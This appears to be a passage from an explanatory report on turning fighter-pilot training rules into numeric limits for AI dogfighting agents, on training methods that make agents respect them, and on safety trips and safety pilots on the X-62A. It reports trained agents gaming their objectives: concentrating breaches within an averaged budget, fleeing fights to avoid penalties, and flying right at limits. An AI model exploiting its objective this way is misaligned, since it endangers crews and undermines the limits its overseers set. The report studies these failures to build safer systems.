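Two more Navy rules deal with losing sight of the other aircraft. A pilot may not make a "blind lead turn", pointing so far ahead of the opponent's path that the opponent disappears from view. When one aircraft attacks with the sun behind it, its pilot takes responsibility for keeping the two aircraft separated because the sun dazzles the other pilot.

Debris is a concern mainly when pilots fire live ammunition. In live gunnery against towed targets, the U.S. Air Force penalises a pilot for firing within 1,000 feet of the target or flying within 800 feet of it. Pilots must be ready to dodge fragments after a hit and leave the target's plane of motion immediately after firing.

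### Altitude floors

The U.S. Air Force allows a full turning fight only at more than 5,000 feet above the ground. Below that, most fights must stop once the defending aircraft has turned through 180 degrees, and pilots may not make rolling or exaggerated vertical manoeuvres. The 1,000-foot hard deck in the AlphaDogfight Trials was therefore much lower than real pilots are allowed for the same kind of fight.

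The Navy's hard deck varies with the training. One U.S. Navy manual sets it at 10,000 feet above the ground and raises it when necessary to stay at least 5,000 feet above the cloud tops. VT-6 sets its hard deck at 6,000 feet and adds a soft deck 5,000 feet higher, below which pilots may not keep flying slowly or at a high angle to the airflow.

VT-6's crews eject at 6,000 feet if their aircraft is out of control, so an aircraft that goes out of control at the hard deck has no height left to recover. The soft deck keeps the flying most likely to cause a loss of control at least 5,000 feet above that point. The squadron also requires an attacker to break off before driving a defender through the hard deck. Under this rule, an agent needs to monitor its opponent's altitude as well as its own.

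### Stopping the fight

The U.S. Air Force has two calls for stopping a mock fight. A "knock-it-off" ends the entire exercise scenario because of danger, such as a stray aircraft, a malfunction or a pilot who has lost track of events, though it can also end a scenario that has served its purpose. A "terminate" stops one fight within the scenario when safety is not at stake, even if an aircraft has gone below the minimum altitude or inside the minimum range. The U.S. Navy is stricter and requires a knock-it-off for any violation of a training rule. If two pilots who can see each other clearly break the minimum range by passing 450 feet apart, an Air Force crew might call "terminate", while a Navy crew has to end the exercise.

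| Rule | U.S. Air Force | U.S. Navy training manuals | VT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum separation | 500 ft, or more at night and in other special cases | 500 ft | 500 ft |
| Closest gun attack | 1,000 ft against F-22s | 1,000 ft | 1,000 ft |
| Gun attacks from the front | None above 135° tail angle inside 9,000 ft | None within 45° of the nose | None head-on or from the beam quarter |
| Floor for a full turning fight | 5,000 ft | 10,000 ft | 6,000 ft |
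| Response to a broken rule | Terminate, or knock-it-off if unsafe | Knock-it-off | Knock-it-off |

The U.S. Navy's main limits date back to at least 1998, when its *Introduction to ACM* included the 500-foot bubble, the 1,000-foot gun range and the ban on head-on gun attacks.

VT-6 lists thirteen triggers for a knock-it-off. Software could check many of them from instruments that an aircraft already carries: low fuel, minimum altitude, excessive speed or load, departure from controlled flight and the edge of the training area. "Loss of SA" (situational awareness) would be harder to check because no instrument measures a pilot's grasp of what is going on.

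An agent has to be engineered to obey a call to stop the fight. Any participant can make the call, and everyone must acknowledge it. An Air Force pilot can also signal "terminate" by rocking the aircraft's wings, which an agent would have to distinguish from ordinary rolling. After a knock-it-off call, the aircraft must separate their flight paths and move to a safe altitude, and VT-6 warns that the risk of a collision rises at this point. Cutting off an agent's commands could leave its aircraft on a collision course, so a pilot or an automated system has to fly it out of the fight.

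### Four families of limit

The manuals mix restrictions that exist for different reasons. For an agent, sorting them into four groups is useful because each group needs different measurements and has different consequences when breached.

| Family | Example | What software measures | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure and flight envelope | No abrupt control inputs in a slow two-seat F-16 | Airspeed | 150 knots |
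| Ground and mid-air collision | No steep dives near the ground | Dive angle and height | 1° per 100 ft of height, up to 45° |
| Training rules | No gun attacks from the front | Tail angle and range | 135° and 9,000 ft |
| Weapon use | No live shots close to a towed target | Range to target | 1,000 ft |

Limits on structure and flight envelope protect an aircraft from its own manoeuvres, and would apply even if it were flying alone. The U.S. Air Force's F-16 procedures prohibit pilots from pushing into negative g to spoil an attacker's aim, and set a minimum of 350 knots for combat manoeuvring at low altitude. Navy students may not lower their flaps in a fight because the aircraft could be flying too fast for the flaps. These limits are usually the easiest to turn into numbers because the aircraft already measures its own speed, load and attitude.

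One collision limit, the dive rule in the table, is already a formula. Below 5,000 feet, the U.S. Air Force limits the dive angle in degrees to the height in feet divided by 100, up to a maximum of 45 degrees. At 3,000 feet, the limit is 30 degrees. A pilot flying at 500 miles an hour who pulls out of that dive at a steady 5 g loses about 560 feet, which leaves plenty of room to start the pull-out late.

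The 500-foot bubble also exists to prevent collisions, but it belongs with the training rules. An F-16 is about 49 feet long, so two of them can't touch unless their centres come within about 50 feet of each other, a tenth of the bubble's distance. An agent that passes an opponent at 400 feet has broken a training rule without coming close to a collision. Engineers may therefore want two separation limits, a wide one that ends the mock fight and a much narrower one that triggers an emergency escape.

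In a mock fight, Air Force pilots simulate gunfire with no ammunition loaded or with the gun made safe. They test the trigger first, and F-16 pilots do this with the aircraft pointed away from other aircraft and populated areas. In live gunnery, the pilot needs clearance to fire and must stop if another aircraft or any surface activity appears where the bullets will land. The weapons engagement zone in the AlphaDogfight Trials represented only whether the agent could hit its opponent. An agent with a real gun would also need information about what else was in the line of fire, including beyond the target.

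### From a rule to a threshold

A numerical limit needs a measured quantity, a threshold, a margin for error and delay, and a consequence for crossing the threshold. The separation bubble rule already contains a number, but choosing what to measure is difficult.

The obvious quantity is the current range. Suppose the agent's position data can be wrong by 30 feet, and 0.3 seconds pass between a measurement and the start of a turn. These are illustrative figures, not those of any particular aircraft. The alarm then has to sound at

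500 + 30 + 0.3 × closure rate

where distances are in feet and the closure rate is in feet per second. For a pursuer closing at 50 miles an hour, the answer is about 550 feet. For a head-on pass at 500 miles an hour each, it is 970 feet, and the aircraft has only begun to turn when it crosses the 500-foot line. A fixed range is therefore generous in a tail chase and far too short in a head-on pass.

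A better quantity is the predicted miss distance, which is how close the two aircraft will come if neither changes course. Let r be the opponent's position relative to the agent and v its relative velocity. The closest approach comes after

t = −(r · v) / |v|²

seconds, and the distance at that moment is

m = |r + tv|

The software can compute m many times a second and predict a breach whenever m is below 500 feet plus a margin for measurement error. If the measured direction of the relative velocity is off by one degree, m can be wrong by about 52 feet when the opponent is 3,000 feet away. Adding this error and the 30-foot position error to the 500-foot limit puts the threshold at about 580 feet. The agent receives the warning two seconds before the pass, in time to act on it.

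Closure rate can have a limit of its own. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, the company's account of its work on the X-62A, reports that pilots on early test flights found the agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied closure to range. The company does not publish the numbers, but such a rule could take the form

maximum closure rate = (range − 500) / T

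where T is the time, in seconds, that the aircraft must always have left before it reaches the bubble. With T set to five seconds, a pursuer could close at 500 feet per second from 3,000 feet away, but at only 100 feet per second, or 68 miles an hour, from 1,000 feet. Pilots judge this by eye and habit. Software can apply it exactly, provided somebody chooses T.

Altitude also has to be defined as height above the ground or height above sea level, because the two can differ by thousands of feet. A deck that rises over cloud depends on the height of the cloud tops, and if the agent has no sensor to measure that, a person has to enter the figure before the fight.

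A breach can lead to anything from a note in the flight log to automatic disconnection of the agent. Air Force crews choose between calling "terminate" and "knock-it-off" by judging on the spot whether safety is at stake. Software needs a substitute for that judgement, such as a second threshold closer to the danger.

When participants in a mixed exercise have conflicting rules, both the Military Aviation Authority and the U.S. Air Force require them to follow the most restrictive ones. For distances and altitudes, software can use the largest minimum. But for conventions such as how to pass at the merge, neither service's version is stricter, so people have to agree on one before take-off.

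### The X-62A's limits

According to Shield AI, a mock fight had to stop if the X-62A went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. Both figures are twice the Air Force's ordinary minimums for a crewed daytime fight.

Shield AI does not explain how these limits were chosen, but they have precedents. One Navy manual sets a hard deck of 10,000 feet. The U.S. Air Force already uses a 1,000-foot bubble for student pilots, and requires crewed aircraft to stay at least that far from remotely piloted ones even when they are in radio and visual contact. An aircraft flown by an experimental agent resembles both cases, so the larger bubble is reasonable. The engineers may instead have meant the 1,000 feet as a margin around the usual 500-foot bubble. The Air Force uses such a margin for mock attacks on the F-22 stealth fighter, which pilots must end by 1,000 feet to stay out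 of a 500-foot bubble.

If 1,000 feet is a margin, a brief dip to 900 feet ends the fight without breaking the underlying rule. If it is the bubble itself, the agent has to start avoiding its opponent much earlier. When two aircraft meet head-on at 500 miles an hour each and the opponent holds its course, the agent has to start a 9 g turn about 3,900 feet away to miss by 1,000 feet, compared with 2,750 feet away to miss by 500 feet. The gun in the AlphaDogfight Trials had a range of only 3,000 feet, so an agent that respected a 1,000-foot bubble would have to turn away from an opponent flying straight at it before it could fire.

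The altitude figure is harder to compare because Shield AI does not say whether it means height above the ground or above sea level. The X-62A flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California, where the ground is about 2,300 feet above sea level. If the limit is measured from sea level, the clearance there is about 7,700 feet, still well above the Air Force's 5,000.

### "Assume the other aircraft does not see you"

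The U.S. Navy and Air Force both have a rule that pilots must assume the other aircraft does not see them. The Air Force adds that the opponent may also manoeuvre unpredictably. The rule contains no number, but pilots immediately understand that they must take full responsibility for avoiding a collision. A computer needs a prediction of what the opponent will do, and the rule allows more than one.

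An opponent that has not seen the agent might hold its course. This case is easy to compute because the predicted miss distance already assumes it. The agent must then keep the two aircraft 500 feet apart as they pass, without the opponent's help.

But an opponent that has not seen the agent might turn into it. Suppose the two are 3,000 feet apart, flying head-on at 500 miles an hour each, and due to pass with 500 feet between them. If the opponent turns towards the agent's path at 5 g, it moves about 330 feet sideways before they meet, which leaves a gap of 170 feet. At 9 g it moves far enough to close the gap completely. To guarantee 500 feet against the hardest possible turn without changing course itself, the agent would have to plan to pass nearly 1,100 feet away.

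Planning for the worst turn at every moment would rule out most dogfighting. An attacker behind its opponent needs several seconds to line up a shot, and in five seconds a 9 g turn can move the opponent thousands of feet. The calculation becomes more workable if it credits the agent with its own ability to turn away. If both aircraft can pull 9 g and the agent responds after a delay of τ seconds, the opponent narrows the gap by roughly

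a × (tτ − τ²/2)

where a is the acceleration, about 290 feet per second squared, and t is the time until they pass. With two seconds to go and a delay of 0.3 seconds, the loss is about 160 feet, so a planned pass of 660 feet would be enough. Someone still has to decide how hard the opponent might turn and how fast the agent will respond. The rule supplies neither figure.

Pilots know when they have lost sight of an opponent, and the Air Force drill then has an attacker turn away from the opponent's last known position and a defender fly predictably. An agent that receives the opponent's position by radio never loses sight in this sense, but its data can go stale. About 1.9 seconds after the last report, an opponent pulling 9 g can be 500 feet from where the agent expects it. Engineers could therefore translate "lost sight" into a limit on the age of the last position report, which would have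 to be well under two seconds to protect a 500-foot bubble.

This limit would not account for what the other pilot can see. An agent with good data might pass safely beneath an opponent's nose, where that pilot cannot see it or correct a mistake. To serve the rule's purpose, the software would need to estimate the view from the other cockpit, including the effects of sun, haze and the aircraft's own structure.

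The rule also works because both sides follow it. According to the U.S. Navy manual, if each aircraft manoeuvres on this assumption, the chances of a mid-air collision "are greatly reduced". If each pilot independently missed a developing conflict once in a hundred passes, both would miss it only once in ten thousand. Two aircraft flown by copies of the same agent might not have that protection, because a situation that causes one copy to miss a conflict could cause the other to miss it too. Setting the separation threshold correctly in each aircraft may not remove this shared weakness.

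## How is an agent trained to keep within the limits?

A numerical limit affects how an agent flies only once engineers build it into the training or the software around the policy. ACE's early agents beat human pilots in simulations that had no rules on how "not to break the airplane", as Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, put it in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. According to Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building*, which covers the same briefing, the rules on structural limits came shortly before live flights. The simulated F-16 could turn no harder than a real one, but the load that a real airframe may carry also depends on whether the aircraft is rolling and what hangs under its wings. Because the simulated airframe could not break, an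 agent gained nothing by keeping within those load limits.

*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in agents trained to plan simulated air strikes. An agent trained on reward alone broke a limit in 44 percent of its test missions. Three quarters of those breaches were entries into closed airspace, which the reward function did not score.

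By 2024 the ACE teams were training agents to respect much more than structural limits. A Defense Department statement in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) lists flight envelope protection, avoidance of the ground and other aircraft, training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. Johns Hopkins APL put training rules into the software that connected the agents to the X-62A, and monitored them there before flights. Neither account explains how the agents learned to comply. Published research offers four main methods, which range roughly from simplest to strictest.

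### Ending the fight at a breach

The program can stop a simulated fight as soon as the agent breaches a limit, so the agent collects no more reward. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) calls this the most straightforward way to handle constraints. It argues that an agent does not need to learn what to do after a breach, since an ideal policy would never breach a limit.

When a breach stops the fight, the agent gives up whatever score it could still expect from the rest of it. Suppose a win scores +1, a loss −1, and a draw or a breach 0. An agent in a good position, with an expected score of 0.6, loses 0.6 by breaching, but an agent with an opponent on its tail might have an expected score of −0.7 and gain 0.7. The AlphaDogfight Trials removed this incentive at the hard deck by counting a breach as a loss.

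Some gambles pay even then. Take a head-on pass that wins 90 percent of the time if it stays within the limits, and so has an expected score of 0.8. If there is a chance q that the pass ends in a breach, and the breach counts as a loss, the pass is worth

0.8 × (1 − q) − q

which stays positive until q reaches 44 percent.

Hard stops can also prevent learning. In *HASARD* (2025), a set of game-like tasks for testing safe learning, one version ends the game when the agent touches lava. In tasks with hard stops like this, two standard learners became so cautious that they earned almost no reward. An agent whose episodes always end at a breach also learns nothing about recovering from one, according to *CaT* (2024), a study of walking robots. This matters in a dogfight because the opponent can cause a breach by turning toward the agent, which then has to know how to recover.

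*CaT* therefore makes the loss of future reward a matter of chance. At each step, the agent forfeits all later reward with probability

δ = max over all limits i of pᵢ × min(1, cᵢ / cᵢᵐᵃˣ)

where cᵢ is the size of the breach, cᵢᵐᵃˣ is a running average of the largest recent breaches of that limit, and pᵢ is the strictness that the designer chooses. For a 500-foot separation bubble with pᵢ = 1 and a typical worst breach of 250 feet, a pass at 450 feet forfeits the remaining reward with a probability of 20 percent, and a pass at 250 feet forfeits it for certain. The simulation itself carries on, so the agent still sees what follows. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) applies the method to spacecraft, and points out that good behaviour elsewhere in the episode cannot make up for a breach.

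### Subtracting a penalty

Designers can also let the fight continue and subtract points. *Light Aircraft Game* (2025) describes an air-combat simulation that subtracts up to one point when an aircraft flies too slowly below a safe altitude. Some designs both subtract points and end the flight. In *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026), the simulation subtracts one point for a near mid-air collision and removes both drones.

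Suppose now that a head-on pass is certain to breach a limit, that the agent wins with probability p, and that the penalty is k. The pass is worth

p − (1 − p) − k = 2p − 1 − k

If the agent has a 51 percent chance of winning, the pass is worth 0.02 without a penalty and −0.08 with a penalty of 0.1, so an agent that can decline the pass and score zero will decline it. At a 90 percent chance, the pass is still worth 0.7 after the penalty, down from 0.8, and the agent attacks. A penalty of 0.1 deters only passes with less than a 55 percent chance of success. Only a penalty of at least 1 would deter every pass.

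Large penalties cause the opposite problem, because the agent can learn to avoid fighting. Suppose ordinary manoeuvring earns the agent an average of 0.3 per fight before penalties and leads to an accidental breach in 5 percent of fights. With a penalty of 10, breaches subtract an average of 0.5 per fight, so the agent does better by flying away and taking a draw. In this example, any penalty between 1 and 6 would work for a skilled agent. But early in training, when clumsy flying might cause a breach in half of fights, any penalty above 0.6 makes flying away the better choice, and an agent that flies away gets no practice at fighting within the limits.

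*ROSARL* (2023) describes the same dilemma in reinforcement learning generally, where small penalties lead to unsafe behaviour and large ones can slow learning. Lu and Chen (2025) encountered the problem in simulated dogfights, as described in *Empowering Aerial Maneuver Games Through Model-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Small changes in the balance between the reward for a kill and the penalty for a crash could make their agent fly recklessly or avoid engaging.

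If the program penalizes an agent for every time step inside the 500-foot bubble, a near-collision can draw a smaller penalty than a mild intrusion. Two aircraft that meet head-on at 500 miles an hour each and barely miss spend only 0.7 seconds inside the bubble, or about 34 steps at fifty steps a second. A pursuer that drifts in to 400 feet, closing at 50 miles an hour, and drifts out at the same rate spends 2.7 seconds inside, or about 136 steps, so its penalty is four times as large. A penalty that grows with closure rate, or with the depth of the intrusion, avoids this.

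### The closure correction

After the X-62A pilots complained about closure, as described in the previous section, engineers at Shield AI added the suggested range-based constraint to the agent's training. The company reports "immediate improvements in precision and safety" at later test events, but gives no figures and does not say whether the constraint was a penalty, a budget or something else.

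A closure limit will probably teach the agent more than a penalty at the bubble. Training discounts later rewards and penalties, so a penalty five seconds away has little influence when the agent builds up too much speed. A closure limit penalises the excess speed itself. Under the five-second rule sketched earlier, an attacker closing steadily at 200 feet per second breaks the limit at 1,500 feet, five seconds before it reaches a 500-foot bubble.

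The episode also shows that a gap in the training can remain after extensive simulation. Shield AI's agents flew millions of simulated dogfights a day and passed two stages of ground testing before they flew, but pilots noticed the closure problem only when they were in the air with the agent. After they described it, the engineers could correct it between flights, without waiting for a formal test event.

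### Setting a budget for breaches

With constrained optimisation, the designer specifies how often breaches may happen, and the training program works out the penalty needed to achieve that. The problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where π is the policy, J_R is its expected reward, J_C its expected cost, and d the budget. If a fight costs 1 when it contains a breach and 0 when it does not, J_C is the share of fights with a breach.

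The most common method trains the policy to maximise J_R − λJ_C. The multiplier λ acts as the price of a breach. After each batch of fights, the program updates it:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (J_C − d))

The penalty for breaches rises while the breach rate is above the allowed rate and falls while it is below. The step size η controls how fast the penalty changes.

Suppose that every head-on pass breaches a limit, that half of all merges offer a 51 percent chance of winning and half offer 90 percent, and that declining is worth zero. The budget allows breaches in 5 percent of fights, the step size is 0.5, and the penalty starts at 0.1, the value that failed earlier. At first the agent declines the 51 percent passes and takes the 90 percent ones, so it breaches in half of its fights. Each update then adds 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.05) = 0.225 to the penalty, which reaches 1.0 after four updates. A pass with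 a 90 percent chance of winning is now worth −0.2, so the agent declines it too.

When there are no breaches, the penalty for a breach falls by 0.025 per update. After nine updates it has dropped from 1.0 to 0.775, just below the 0.8 that a good pass earns, so the agent attacks again for one batch and the penalty jumps back to 1.0. One batch in ten therefore has breaches in half of its fights, so the average breach rate is exactly 5 percent. A fixed penalty of 0.1 would have left the rate at 50 percent. If the designers later made a win worth 10 points and a loss −10, the adjustable penalty would climb to about 8 without anyone having to reset it.

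Real policies change more gradually than this, but their training does oscillate. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, attribute the oscillation to the multiplier responding only after violations, and propose a penalty that applies before they occur. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats updating the multiplier as a control problem, like holding a temperature steady, and reports smaller oscillations.

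### What an average permits

The budget limits an average, so the best policy usually uses all of it. In the example, the agent does best by attacking in one in ten of the favourable merges, or 5 percent of all fights. If only one fight in twenty had a favourable merge, the agent could attack head-on in every one of them and still meet its budget. A pilot in one of those fights would be certain to face a breach, even though 95 percent of the agent's fights had none.

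Bagci and colleagues measured this effect in strike planning. They trained several agents under a 5 percent budget and tested each in five scenarios, with 200 missions per scenario. One agent broke a limit in 3.9 percent of its missions overall, within the budget, but all of its breaches happened in one scenario, where it lost at least one crewed aircraft in 19.5 percent of missions. Another broke a limit in 3.4 percent of missions overall and 17 percent in its worst scenario. Other agents trained by the same methods stayed within 5 percent in every scenario, so the result depended partly on luck in training.

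A sensible precaution would be to give a dogfighting agent a separate budget for each kind of engagement, such as head-on merges, tail chases and low-altitude fights. A finer-grained approach uses a neural network to estimate a separate multiplier for every situation. However, *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such a network can wrongly penalise safe situations that resemble dangerous ones. In a dogfight, that could make an agent avoid legitimate gun positions just outside the minimum range.

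Setting the budget d to zero closes the loophole in theory. But J_C − d can then never be negative, so the penalty weight can never fall, and every accidental breach in training raises it permanently.

### Agents that comply by not fighting

Lu and Chen tested different budgets in one-against-one dogfights, using the same open-source flight model as the AlphaDogfight Trials. A fight counted as 1 against the budget if the agent's aircraft crashed or suffered a destructive overload. With a budget of zero, the agent became passive, won less often and drew many fights. Moderate budgets gave a clearly better win-loss ratio than no limit, presumably because an aircraft that crashes cannot win. A budget of 0.2 gave the best ratio, and Lu and Chen used it for the rest of the training.

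That budget allows an accident in one fight in five, which is far too many for an aircraft with a person in it. The experiment also did not penalize the agent for passing close to its opponent. It supports the idea that some restraint can improve an agent's fighting, but does not show that an agent can learn to stay 500 feet away and still win.

*MSMAR-RL* (Zhao, Zhao and Li, 2025) compared four methods in a simulated high-speed chase. A drone had to get within 300 metres of another drone while staying 1,000 metres away from obstacles.

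| Training method | Chases that succeeded | Time steps outside danger | Time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 62% | 86.3% | 49 s |
| Fixed penalty | 0% | 100% | Never |
| Budget with a multiplier | 48% | 97.9% | 124 s |
| Separate recovery policy | 62% | 99.0% | 87 s |

The penalised drone had a perfect safety record but never caught a target. In the fourth method, a network predicts several steps ahead whether the drone is heading for danger, and if so, a second policy trained only to escape takes over. The drone using this method succeeded as often as the unrestricted drone but took longer. Zhao and colleagues call the method "zero-constraint-violation", which overstates its safety, since the drone entered danger in 19 percent of its chases.

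These results are suggestive at best. The success rates are all multiples of one twenty-first, so the test probably consisted of 21 chases, which would make the gap between 62 and 48 percent three chases. The test also included only one fixed penalty. Its failure shows that it was too heavy for the task, but a lighter one might have done better.

Bagci and colleagues show how an agent can become too cautious to attack. Their agents could always stand down, which earned a modest reward without breaking any limits. In two of the five scenarios a safe and effective plan existed, but the agents trained under constraints recommended one in only 3 of 30 cases and declined to attack in 23. The unconstrained agent found such a plan in 3 of 6 cases, after a period in training when about two thirds of its missions in that scenario broke a limit. Training under constraints did not allow so many failures.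 It takes 59 trials in a row without a breach to show with 95 percent confidence that a plan breaks a limit no more than 5 percent of the time, and an agent that retreats after every early breach may never complete them.

A low breach rate therefore means little unless the agent also has to fight. Shield AI set both safety and combat targets for the X-62A. It aimed for near-zero safety violations. It also expected the agent to win more than 90 percent of the fights it began on the offensive and to die in fewer than 10 percent of those it began on the defensive. An agent that ran away would have failed the first combat target.

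### Removing commands from the agent's choice

The strictest method removes dangerous commands from the agent's choices. Before the agent acts, a program checks the available commands and sets the probability of any forbidden one to zero, so the agent cannot choose it however large the reward. Lu and Chen did not restrict their agent in this way, but it picks from 45 combinations of changes in roll, pitch and speed, few enough for a program to check them all.

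The check has to look well ahead, because one that looked only a single step ahead would allow every command until no safe one was left. When two aircraft fly head-on at 500 miles an hour each, they get only 29 feet closer in a fiftieth of a second, so almost no single command causes a breach. But to keep 500 feet from an opponent that holds its course, the agent has to start turning about 2,750 feet away.

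Rastgoftar (2026), in *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight*, calculates in advance which commands are allowed in each state of a simulated hypersonic vehicle. The restriction applies both during and after learning, regardless of the reward. The vehicle has two controls and no opponent. In a dogfight, the same calculation would have to assume how hard the other aircraft might turn, and a cautious assumption would rule out many of the commands used in a fight.

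Restriction works very well for limits that a program can check beforehand. Bagci and colleagues removed every strike route that crossed closed airspace from one agent's choices, and the agent never entered that airspace in 6,000 test missions. A similar agent without the restriction entered it in 76 of 3,000 missions when it drew its plans at random from its policy. But the restriction did not protect against enemy missiles, and the restricted agent lost more aircraft.

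For risks that depend on how a mission unfolds, researchers trained five networks to predict the chance of a breach. The agent could choose only plans for which the highest of the five predictions was 5 percent or less. It broke a limit in 35 of 6,000 test missions, and in no more than 3 percent of missions in any scenario. It was the only learning agent in the study that kept breaches to 5 percent of missions or fewer in every scenario, both with its preferred plan and with plans drawn at random from its policy. The 5 percent limit is not a guarantee, because it relies on predictions.

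Engineers can also restrict an agent by giving it fewer tasks. In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026), a learned policy decides how simulated F-16s engage opponents beyond visual range, while conventional scripted software handles collision avoidance, reactions to threats and the return to base. This division keeps the safety-critical code readable, but it suits long-range combat better than a dogfight, where avoiding the opponent and attacking it are part of the same manoeuvre.

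An agent trained with dangerous commands removed never experiences their consequences, so it doesn't learn to avoid them. If the check that blocks those commands fails or someone switches it off, the agent may use them freely. Penalizing the agent for attempting a forbidden command, as well as blocking the command, would reduce that risk.

### Flying along the edge

An agent that has learned a limit perfectly will often fly right up to it, because its reward keeps rising until it gets there. Under the damage formula in the AlphaDogfight Trials, an agent that must stay 1,000 feet from its opponent does the most damage per second at exactly 1,000 feet. If its range measurements have a typical error of 30 feet, it will be too close about half the time. If the errors follow a normal distribution, training it to stay 1,050 feet away would cut that to about 5 percent, and training it to stay 1,100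 feet away would cut it to less than 0.05 percent.

Catak, Altunkaya and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Flight Envelope Protection*, used such a margin when they trained a controller to correct a pilot's excessive commands on an F-16 model. The penalty began at 90 percent of the maximum angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle grows too large, the wing loses lift. The penalty for excessive load had no such margin and grew with the square of the excess, which does little to discourage small breaches. Before weighting, a 5 percent overload brought a penalty of only 0.0025 points per step. If any quantity exceeded its limit by half, the episode ended immediately with an additional penalty of 600 points.

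In the most demanding test, the controller stayed inside the flight envelope but used the angle-of-attack limit more aggressively than a conventional design did. That may be desirable in a dogfight, where unused turning ability is a disadvantage. But it leaves less room for gusts, delays and sensor errors, so the people who set the limit need to know that the agent will fly at or near it.

### Unfamiliar situations

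Simulation can provide strong evidence of how an agent behaves in familiar situations. About 3,000 fights in a row without a breach are enough to show with 95 percent confidence that an agent breaches its limits in fewer than one fight in a thousand. A simulator that runs millions of fights a day can produce that many in minutes. The result holds only for the opponents, sensor errors and aircraft behaviour in that simulator. One of Bagci and colleagues' agents settled on a single plan for all five scenarios. It broke no limits in four of them, but in the fifth it lost aircraft in 153 of 200 missions.

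Engineers vary the simulation at random to try to make the agent familiar with a wider range of conditions. In 2025, Lockheed Martin and the US Air Force Test Pilot School did this for Have Remy, a project in which agents flew the X-62A to evade simulated missiles. They hoped the real aircraft would fall within the range of simulated ones, and Aerospace America reports that participants judged the transfer from simulation to the aircraft successful.

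The agents still surprised the crew. To turn left, one of them banked right and pushed the nose away, and the negative g lifted the two people aboard out of their seats. No report describes this as a breach, and it may have been a good way to dodge a missile. An agent will avoid such a manoeuvre only if someone has thought to set a limit on negative g, and only as reliably as its training carries over to the real aircraft. In Have Remy, the crew took back control whenever an agent exceeded the safety parameters.

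## What takes over when the agent approaches a limit?

Training can make breaches rare, but nobody can yet show that a trained policy will stay within its limits in every situation it might meet. Testing alone can't show this. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) cites the civil aviation standard for an "extremely improbable" failure, one in a billion flight hours. To show with 95 percent confidence that it meets that standard, an agent would have to fly about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years, without a failure. Simulated hours are quicker to collect, but a DARPA manager quoted by ADBR, an Australian defence magazine, said that live flights of the X-62A differed in places from the simulated results, but raised no major issues.

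High risk and a "lack of independent control" had historically kept machine learning out of aircraft, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's statement *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Independent control means being able to stop the agent no matter what it does. On the X-62A, an automatic system and a pilot can each do this.

### The X-62A's safety trips

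The automatic system monitors over 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation news publication. When the aircraft approaches one, a safety trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and then hands it to the safety pilot. It stabilises the aircraft first because a trip can happen in the middle of a hard rolling turn, and the pilot would otherwise have to work out what the aircraft was doing before correcting it. Even so, Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot and a safety pilot for ACE, found the trips disconcerting. He said that "things still look like they're going bad initially", and then slowly improve.

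Engineers proved this system in the late 1990s, and the school relied on it for more than two decades while testing other experimental flight controls. In 2022, engineers gave the aircraft new computers and software to run learned policies but left the safety trips unchanged. Gray explained that the trips already protected the aircraft very well. *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight*, an announcement by the flight-test company Calspan, calls the unmodified safety systems an "ultimate risk mitigator".

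According to Edwards Air Force Base, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight. If they had also rewritten the safety system, its two decades of evidence would no longer have applied, and they would have been using one unproven program to guard against another.

Gray told The Air Current that all these flights were rated "low risk", which in flight testing means no riskier than normal F-16 flying. He also called the agents "completely unproven robots". Flights with unproven agents could be rated low risk because the rating depended on the protection around the agent, not on evidence that the agent itself was safe. Relying on this protection also made testing faster. Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports that engineers switched agents on board in minutes, and that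 one team could update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours.

The trips keep the aircraft inside a safe operating envelope, but that alone doesn't keep it from hitting other aircraft. Two fighters can collide while both are at a safe speed, load and attitude.

### The safety pilot

A safety pilot can disconnect the agent at any moment, including for reasons that no numerical limit covers. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) confirms that the X-62A still carried test pilots for this purpose in February 2026. DARPA describes the July 2026 flights of converted F-16s as "human-on-the-loop" testing, in which a person supervises the agent without approving each action.

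Test planners have to give the safety pilot enough time to act. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines the hazards of a proposed flight in which a neural network would fly as wingman to another aircraft. It treats the safety pilot as the last safeguard. The plan also calls for engineers to simulate every scenario beforehand, and for enough buffer space for a pilot on either aircraft to recover from a breach.

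In a head-on pass, such a buffer disappears quickly. Edwards Air Force Base reports that in nose-to-nose engagements the X-62A and a crewed F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that speed is the closure rate, the distance between them was shrinking by 1,760 feet every second. A safety pilot who took one second to notice a problem and react would have had 240 feet left. A safety pilot can therefore stop an agent that flies badly for several seconds, but can't be the only protection against a sudden turn as the two aircraft meet.

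### Runtime assurance

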